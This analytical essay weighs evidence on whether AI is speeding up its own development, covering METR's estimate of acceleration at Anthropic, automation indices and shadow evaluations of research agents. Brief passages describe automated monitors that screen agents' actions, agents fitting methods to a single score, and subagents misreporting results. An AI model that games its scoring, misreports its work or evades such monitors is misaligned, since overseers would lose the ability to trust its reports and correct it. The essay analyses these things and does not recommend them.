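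The usual solution would be to count code only if it affects the successor through the development process, and to ignore effects through the budget. This has some justification, because income from selling furniture would buy the same chips, so the purchase doesn't depend on AI having improved any part of AI development. But a kernel that saves 1% of training time is worth roughly what it would cost to buy 1% more computing power. It is hard to justify counting the kernel but not the equivalent revenue, except that people who ask about RSI want to know whether AI can do AI research. I think that reason is good enough for a definition, though leaving revenue out of a forecast would be a mistake.

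Answering the question about the successor also requires specifying what would have happened without the agent's code. The company might have had no fix at all, or an engineer might have written the same fix a week later. Comparing with no fix measures how important the code was, while comparing with the engineer's fix measures how much difference it made that AI wrote it. The second comparison is usually better for judging RSI, because a line that every training run depends on may be one that any engineer would have written in a minute.

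Often nobody can make either comparison precisely. A company can time a kernel before and after a change, but it has to test an AI-written data filter on training runs much smaller than the real one, and the results may differ at full scale. The purpose test is therefore easier to apply to code that saves time or money than to code that changes what the successor learns.

### Why the company-wide share can't settle it

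Suppose a fraction $q$ of a company's merged code passes the purpose test, and AI wrote a share $T$ of that code and a share $O$ of all the other code. The company-wide share $S$ is then

$$S = qT + (1 - q)O$$

If $S$ is 80% and half of the code passes, AI must have written at least 60% of the code that passes. Even if AI wrote all the code that fails, that would account for only 50 of the 80 percentage points, so the other 30 must come from the half that passes. If only a tenth passes, $T$ could be anything from zero to 100%. It would be zero if AI wrote none of the code that passes and about 89% of the rest, and 100% if AI wrote all of the code that passes and about 78% of the rest.

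If the relevant code is a fifth of the total or less, an 80% share sets no lower limit on $T$. Anthropic publishes neither $q$ nor $T$. The repaired training jobs show that Claude does some relevant work, so $T$ is very unlikely to be zero, but a single repair doesn't show how large $T$ is.

OpenAI's figure has the same problem. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that its models were "authoring or co-authoring" a similar percentage of its code. Two companies could report the same share even if agents mostly built products at one and mostly worked on training at the other. Business Standard may well be right to conclude that the feedback loop "is already running at Anthropic", but the 80% figure it cites doesn't show how much of the work is part of that loop.

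Developers could publish more useful information without revealing their code. They already have records of which software each training run used, so they could report the AI-written share of that software separately from the share for products. They could also list the AI-written changes that saved the most training time or had the largest measured effect on a model. Developers could report these selectively, but outsiders could at least compare them with Google DeepMind's 1%, still one of the few public figures that connect a particular piece of AI-written code to the cost of training a frontier model.

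## How much AI-written code speeds up model development

Google DeepMind could measure the effect of its kernel because the kernel's only purpose was to save time. Nobody can measure the combined effect of thousands of merged changes that way, so people have to estimate how much AI speeds up AI development from code counts, staff polls, experiments and benchmark scores.

The most thorough estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. Anthropic's engineers also merge eight times as much code as they did before 2025, and in informal polls they have estimated that they are about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. These numbers could all be right, because they measure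 different things.

### From code to faster progress

Suppose the engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and the other half choosing what to try, reading results and talking to colleagues. If an agent makes the coding eight times faster, her four hours of coding take half an hour, and she finishes the day's work in four and a half hours, 1.78 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 8$. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the other four hours would remain, so the speedup can never exceed 2.

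The calculation assumes that she keeps the same mix of work, so her code output also rises only 1.78 times. To produce eight times as much code, she has to write more code per hour of other work. She might test eight versions of the data filter instead of one. The eighth version is probably worth less than the first, so her useful output grows less than her code does.

Her company gains even less. If every engineer tests more filters, they all have to wait for the same chips. And a company that does twice as much research won't improve its models twice as fast, because some of the work is duplicated and part of the improvement comes from larger training runs. The table shows these steps for one invented case.

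| Quantity | What it compares | Invented value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | Code merged per person per day, now and earlier | 8 times | Starting point |
| Uplift | A person's useful output with AI and without it | 2.8 times | Coding is half the work, and extra code is worth less and less |
| Company research output | Useful research by the whole company, with AI and without it | 1.7 times | People and computing power matter equally, and AI adds no computing power |
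| Acceleration factor | The present rate of model improvement and an earlier rate | 1.15 times | Some work is duplicated, and half of all improvement comes from larger training runs |

Each step takes a square root, and the last one then applies the result to only half of the improvement. More generally,

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^{\,xyz}$$

Here $c$ is the increase in code output, $a$ is the acceleration factor, and $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the exponents for the three steps. With all three exponents at 0.5, eight times as much code makes models improve 15% faster. With all three at 0.8, it makes them improve 95% faster. Nobody knows the true exponents, so the same increase in code could speed up improvement slightly or nearly double it.

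Uplift compares work with AI to work without it, while an acceleration factor compares two periods, and AI may have helped in both. For example, if AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period and makes it 2.4 times as fast now, the current uplift is 2.4 but the acceleration factor is 2.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's eightfold figure compares the second quarter of 2026 with the years 2021 to 2024. It is good evidence that working habits changed enormously. The increase came so soon after coding agents arrived that the agents very likely caused it. But the figure doesn't measure the value of the extra code.

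Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code output nevertheless implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, and each took half of an engineer's time, code output could at most have doubled. It rose by more than that, so the other work can't have been a strict bottleneck. Engineers must have found uses for the extra code, and if they spend their time sensibly, those uses have some value. Kwa tries several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work, and all of them give an uplift above 2.

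A common model of this kind, the Cobb-Douglas function, shows roughly how the argument works. If coding was half of the job and engineers still do as much of everything else as before, their uplift is

$$u = (8v)^{0.5}$$

where $v$ is the average value of a line of code now, compared with a line before 2025. If the lines are equally valuable, $u$ is 2.8. If agents write two lines where a person would have written one, $v$ is 0.5 and the uplift is exactly 2. If a line is worth only a quarter as much as before, the uplift is 1.4.

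Kwa assumes that quality and verbosity have not changed, which in effect sets $v$ to 1. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, and nobody has published a measurement of $v$ for Anthropic. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no person other than himself did.

One reply to Kwa describes what a low $v$ might look like in practice. The commenter's team can test more product ideas than before, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. Research could be similar if it is limited by good ideas rather than by the code to test them. The engineer would then learn sooner that seven of her eight filters don't help, which is useful, though less than eight times as useful.

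Some evidence suggests that agents' code is often worse than it looks. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of changes that recent agents had written for a standard set of software problems. The changes passed the automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Anthropic's count includes only merged code, so it should already exclude the worst changes. How many it excludes depends on how carefully the company's reviewers work, now that they have eight times as much code to read.

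Outside the AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The gap may be smaller in model development, because a faster kernel saves time on the next training run, while a new app needs users to notice it. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat an increase in code as an increase in results.

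### What engineers believe about their own speed

Asking people is a more direct way to estimate uplift. Anthropic polled 130 of its staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. By October, informal Slack polls gave an average of around twelve times for people using the company's most capable internal model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

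Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the Slack answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a person's own gain differs from the company's. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of another staff survey because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

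The best-known example of that difficulty is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The speed result is out of date, because the developers used tools from before agents could work alone for hours. It also came from a small group working on familiar code, where experts need the least help. But random assignment made it much stronger evidence about cause than any poll, and it showed that competent people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same proportion would reduce the March median from 4 to 2.7 and the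 October average from 12 to 8. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, though, especially from people comparing themselves with a way of working that many of them gave up a year ago.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although the margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part, or had held back tasks, rather than work without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the work for which AI was most useful. This problem will get worse as the tools improve, and it may soon be impossible to find a normal group of engineers who will work without them.

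Other estimates from the first half of 2026 are lower than Anthropic's. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, listed in its *Featured Research*, the median reported change in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, puts the speedup for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

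Some of the gap comes from the questions, because output and value can rise by different amounts. An engineer who now writes tests and small tools she would once have skipped might truthfully report four times the output but much less than four times the value. The same problem affects estimates from records of agents' work. Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code to set an upper limit on the gain. Adding up how long each job would have taken by hand gives only an upper limit because people give agents many jobs they would never have done themselves.

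### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR avoided most of these difficulties in its November assessment by looking at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. If AI is speeding up model development, that rate should have risen, whatever Anthropic's engineers believe about their own work.

METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys.

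The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. Like the original, it scores models by a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $k_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. All the values are fitted together to the known scores, so two models' capability scores can be compared even if the models weren't tested on the same benchmarks. According to a third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect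 it to Epoch's public data, so its scores don't correspond directly to the published ones.

To look for acceleration, analysts plot capability against release date and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The acceleration factor is the second line's slope divided by the first's. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

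METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval assumes the method is right and covers only statistical noise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

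The date of the bend, where the two lines meet, is one such choice. When Anthropic made a similar calculation for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it got a factor of 1.86 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the bend at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was only two months old, so the second line was very short and a single strong model could change its slope a lot. METR's 1.9 is considerably more reliable than 4.28 because METR had a full year of models after its bend.

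METR also had unreleased models. The three newest, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR says its own estimate is higher because of the newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the released models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that account much harder to defend, because progress stayed fast after the jump.

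The most awkward result is that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny describes two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its apparent acceleration an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading. The public evidence doesn't show which is right, and 1.4 is well within the range that METR says would not surprise it.

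The measured acceleration could also be high because the baseline was low, and METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was a fifth higher than the measured one, an acceleration of 1.9 would become 1.6. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and it says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

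### Why Anthropic sped up

Even a perfect measurement of acceleration would not show what caused it. The most obvious alternative to AI is computing power, since larger training runs have driven much of AI's progress. If training computing power grows by the same factor each year, it adds roughly the same number of points to the index each year, so it could make the index rise faster only if its own growth sped up. METR is confident that this does not explain the change.

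That leaves AI assistance and everything else, such as hiring, better management or a new idea. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If Anthropic now improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 would come from AI. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

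The share has probably grown over the year. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the index first turned upward. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, compared several possible growth curves by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new way of training models can therefore speed up progress across the industry even if agents write none of the code.

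METR couldn't run an experiment to separate the causes, because it had no identical company without AI to compare with Anthropic, and Anthropic didn't stop using AI for half the year. Part of the public case is that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace, but they are also consistent with a much smaller effect. In the formula linking code to progress, an uplift of 4 gives an acceleration of 1.2 with exponents of 0.5 and 1.7 with exponents of 0.8. An uplift of 12 gives anything from 1.4 to 3. The case for AI as the main cause therefore rests largely on the lack of a good alternative explanation and on internal evidence that the public can't see.

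Employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions are less important so far, although METR saw some signs that they will soon play a larger role. If METR is right, the pace of improvement has roughly doubled at a company where people still direct the research. That would not count as RSI under the autonomy definition, and it would not show that the loop would sustain itself.

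### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

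Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it and increase the risks that worry METR. This concern is reasonable, but Anthropic would want to keep the same information from competitors anyway.

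thezvi takes METR to be implying that the public argument is only the part it was free to make, and that the full case is stronger. Possibly, but METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, and says that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit it together. Readers shouldn't assume that everything behind the redactions points the same way.

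There are better reasons to take the conclusion seriously. METR accepts no payment for such work, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. The conclusion also went against METR's expectations, which makes it more persuasive. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gets harder over time and progress depends on growing computing power. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the data, though they still disagree among themselves.

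METR's independence was limited. It relied on two Anthropic researchers for much of the data and some of the analysis. The interviews excluded especially sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors would welcome news that its progress had doubled.

A second METR report from the same day makes it look less likely that Anthropic is exaggerating. It reviews the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands under its safety policy.

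### Doubts about a continuing acceleration

The writer Ramez Naam argued the opposite in a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He cited public evidence, including OpenAI's tests of its models on real research tasks, where he judged progress to be flat.

METR's report came out two months later and used data Naam could not have had, so it supersedes his reading of Anthropic's overall pace. But it doesn't refute his point about research tasks, because the index consists largely of tasks with answers a computer can check, which METR says could make it overstate progress. A model might become much better at well-specified problems without getting much better at deciding which experiment to run. Flat results on real research tasks and a steep rise in the index would then both be correct, and the acceleration might fade once most of the remaining obstacles were decisions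 of that kind.

Revenue growth is another common sign of acceleration, but a less reliable one. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three to four a year, and Anthropic's by a factor of ten. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, and it would have done so even if neither company's growth rate had changed. Industry-wide averages of model capability can mislead in the same way when the fastest-improving developer takes the lead.

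METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power for training or experiments, a lack of data, or a limit to algorithmic improvements. It found no evidence that any of them would seriously hold back Anthropic in the next twelve months, and it sees a significant risk of even faster progress. It is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the eleven weeks as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR worried about or why it changed its mind.

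## How much of the research AI systems decide for themselves

Anthropic employees told METR that AI speeds up the company's research mainly by assisting people. Anyone who reserves "RSI" for development without human direction will therefore want to know which decisions people have handed over to AI.

Even the engineer's data filter involved six kinds of work. Someone had to decide that duplicate text was worth removing, plan a fair comparison of the old and new filters, write the code, run the test, judge whether the difference was real, and decide whether to train the next model on the result. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers disagreed about how fast and how far AI would automate such work, but all of them expected it to do the most in software engineering. What Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own staff suggests that this is roughly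 what has happened.

| Step | In the filter example | What AI does now | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Is duplicate text worth a week's work? | Suggests ideas, though high-level planning is a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write | Research priorities |
| Designing the experiment | Which filters to compare, and on how large a model | Can design a whole series of experiments toward a fixed goal | The goal and how to score it |
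| Writing the code | Rewrite the filter | Writes most of it | What to ask for and what to merge |
| Running it | Start the test runs and restart any that crash | Starts, monitors and repairs runs | When to step in |
| Judging the result | Did the new filter help, or was it luck? | Analyses results and criticises drafts | Which results to trust |
| Deciding what to train | Should the next model use the new filter? | Supplies the analysis | Whether to scale up, pause or release |

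### What Claude "leads" at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index takes its scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company. (O\*NET is a catalogue of American jobs and their tasks.) Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

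At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. The agent's work on the engineer's filter fits level 4, although she chose the problem and approved the result.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves more than 64% at level 3, so close human direction was still the most common arrangement. The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research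 and development*, could easily give a different impression, because "drives" suggests that Claude chooses what to research.

Anthropic used its own models as the raters, working from Slack messages and other internal records. The models may miss instructions that people gave in conversation, and so rate a closely directed job as one that Claude led. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is also a matter of opinion. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and most of Anthropic's work falls just below the boundary, so slightly more generous ratings could raise the 26% considerably. But generous raters would have raised February's figure too, so the increase is probably better evidence than the 26% itself.

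Even a real increase could have two causes. People may have stopped directing work that they used to direct, or agents may have taken on work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, if a team closely directs 100 jobs and then adds 35 small ones that Claude leads, Claude's share rises from zero to 26% without anyone giving up a decision. Anthropic's staff use Claude for work they would once have skipped, so added work may account for some of the increase.

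Supervision at level 4 also varies. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, too many for anyone to follow most of what they did. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These monitors are designed to detect dangerous behaviour, not weak research, so they don't replace the engineer who approves a change.

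Epoch AI also mentions that any index of this type could miss progress made by future systems, because the task list describes how people do AI research and those systems might do it another way.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full automated researcher in 2028. The company announced on 6 September that it had reached the first goal. It uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

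The definition covers only the middle of the research process, because a well-defined task already has its question and "under human direction" means that someone else judges the results. It also sets no limit on how much help the system may need. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention, and the company says steering matters more as tasks get more complex. If an agent has an even chance of needing help in every six hours of work, it will finish a 24-hour task unaided only about once in sixteen attempts. This estimate is crude, and some interventions may have happened because the researcher changed her mind, not because the agent was stuck. Still, "a few days" describes the size of the task, not how long the agent can work alone.

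OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories. Every kind of research activity grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown notably. Attendance has fallen at some teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

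High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output, measured in tokens. This probably understates their influence on plans, because a suggestion that redirects a month of work can fit in one sentence, while a routine script runs to thousands of tokens. But the measure is consistent with OpenAI's own account, in which people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calls the intern "a parallel execution layer around human researchers", which seems about right.

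### A problem that came with a score

Anthropic's best example of Claude doing research end to end is a project from April 2026 on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this by having a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one, then checking how much of the stronger model's ability comes through despite the weaker model's mistakes. The usual measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

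$$G = \frac{P - P_{\text{floor}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here $P$ is the strong model's score under weak supervision, $P_{\text{floor}}$ is the weak supervisor's own score, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

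Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves, tested their ideas and shared findings with one another. With the invented floor of 60% and ceiling of 80%, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people would work in a normal week. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent is a better researcher per hour. But the computing bill was only about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, and a company can buy 800 agent-hours in a few days by running agents in parallel.

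People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because agents that make many attempts against a single score find methods that suit that particular test. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a verifiable task because the agents could always check their progress against a number.

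Both descriptions are fair, since nobody told the agents what to try. But the agents had a score, which replaced much of the fifth step, judging the result. A researcher who asks whether duplicate text harms a model's reasoning has no such score until she decides what to measure, and a bad choice can ruin the rest of the study.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also directly tested one small part of research judgement. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a point where the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the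 researcher's was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview managed 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of being better. As Anthropic acknowledges, these percentages therefore don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong. The models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge was evidently not just preferring whatever a model wrote.

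The two results can be combined. If a fraction $w$ of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, a model with these scores would beat her on a share

$$0.64w + 0.20(1 - w)$$

of all decisions. This exceeds one half only if $w$ is above 0.68, so she would have to be going astray about two times in three. Real sessions also contain many middling decisions that neither set covers, and a suggestion that loses to a strong move may be nearly as good, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

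The test suggests that such a model is useful to a researcher who can tell when she is lost and asks for advice then. A researcher who always followed its advice would probably do worse than one who never did, unless her own plans were unusually poor. Knowing when to distrust one's own plan takes research judgement, and in this test Anthropic supplied that judgement by choosing the moments.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because the models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. However, it covers only single steps. As Anthropic says, an investigation is largely a chain of such steps, but someone also has to notice when the whole investigation is unproductive.

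### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested longer chains with what they call a shadow evaluation. They obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question without its methods or findings, and the papers' authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing for a conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

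One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 of model use, computing credits, access to the open web and a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Apart from the extension, people intervened only to patch a bug in the harness and to ask for a more readable draft.

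The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They had found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents handled setbacks poorly. The agent on the personas paper planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, mostly because of small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, though it had 110 hours left before its original deadline. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference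 "a huge leap".

Criticism didn't help much. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and over fifteen rounds their own review agent never recommended acceptance. Its comments identified many of the flaws that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents faked or hid results, and when subagents misreported something, the main agent caught it each time.

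Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw might have been a poor combination, so Kirgis and colleagues also gave the second question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex. Unlike Opus 4.8, which left budget unused, GPT-5.6 Sol used its budget in just over two days. It also found more realistic data, but its experiments were still underpowered and it contributed nothing new. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the research harness. This small attempt at one kind of self-improvement had little success. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had.

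Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the design gave agents no way to report that they had failed. The original authors also had months to work and far more computing power. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the papers failed so clearly and the agents left so much of their budget unspent. But it describes two models from mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 as a researcher, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models.

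Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a Claude model as the judge. But success can be easier to recognize in open-ended coding than in research. In Anthropic's example, training jobs kept crashing and nobody knew the cause, but everyone would know the problem was solved when the crashes stopped. Research questions often have no such clear sign of success, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at telling whether they had answered theirs.

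### Is judgement the main obstacle or the next skill?

Anthropic's essay acknowledges an objection to its own evidence, which is that the work humans still do may be the work that matters most. In the shadow evaluations, for example, the agents had all the engineering skill they needed, but their results were of little use because experiments on the wrong data lead to bad conclusions, however quickly and competently they are run. If this is true of research in general, automating everything except judgement gives people a powerful tool, but they still decide the direction of the research.

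Anthropic answers that AI seldom advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude does this work well. Kirgis and colleagues partly agree. They say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores, and that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress.

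This answer is convincing about where improvements come from, but it understates the importance of choosing among them. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. When an experiment takes a week of someone's time, that limit rules out many weak ideas before anyone has to judge them. If agents can run all the experiments, the scarce skill is picking the few ideas that deserve a place in an expensive training run. Judgement may therefore take up a smaller share of the hours but matter more to the outcome.

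Anthropic suggests that research taste may be something models fail at for a time and then learn, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The improvement in the next-step test supports this a little. So does the poor record of people who work on AI at predicting which part of their job it will master next. In the survey by Kirgis and colleagues, most respondents were wrong about the engineering.

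Developers could also plausibly train it with reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable grader. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations found many real flaws that the agents then failed to fix. If models can recognise good research before they can produce it, developers could use the reviewers as graders. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper or would have rejected any paper.

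Larger decisions are harder to learn from. A bug fix passes or fails its tests within minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and a developer makes few such choices. Models therefore seem likely to get good at choosing the next experiment well before the next project. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose projects.

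An AI system with better judgement would not necessarily make the decisions, either. OpenAI may one day have an agent that is better than its researchers at deciding whether to scale up a model, but the company could still require a person to make that decision for safety or accountability. Under the autonomy definition, that policy would keep OpenAI from reaching RSI, even if its models were capable of making the decision themselves.

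## What the definition changes in forecasts

Suppose one forecaster predicts that by the end of 2028 an AI model will be able to build its successor alone, and another predicts that one will actually do so. If a policy keeps people in charge, the first forecaster could be right and the second wrong. Headlines would probably describe both as predicting RSI by 2028.

The four definitions put even more distance between answers. People who accept every published figure can still disagree by years about when RSI begins.

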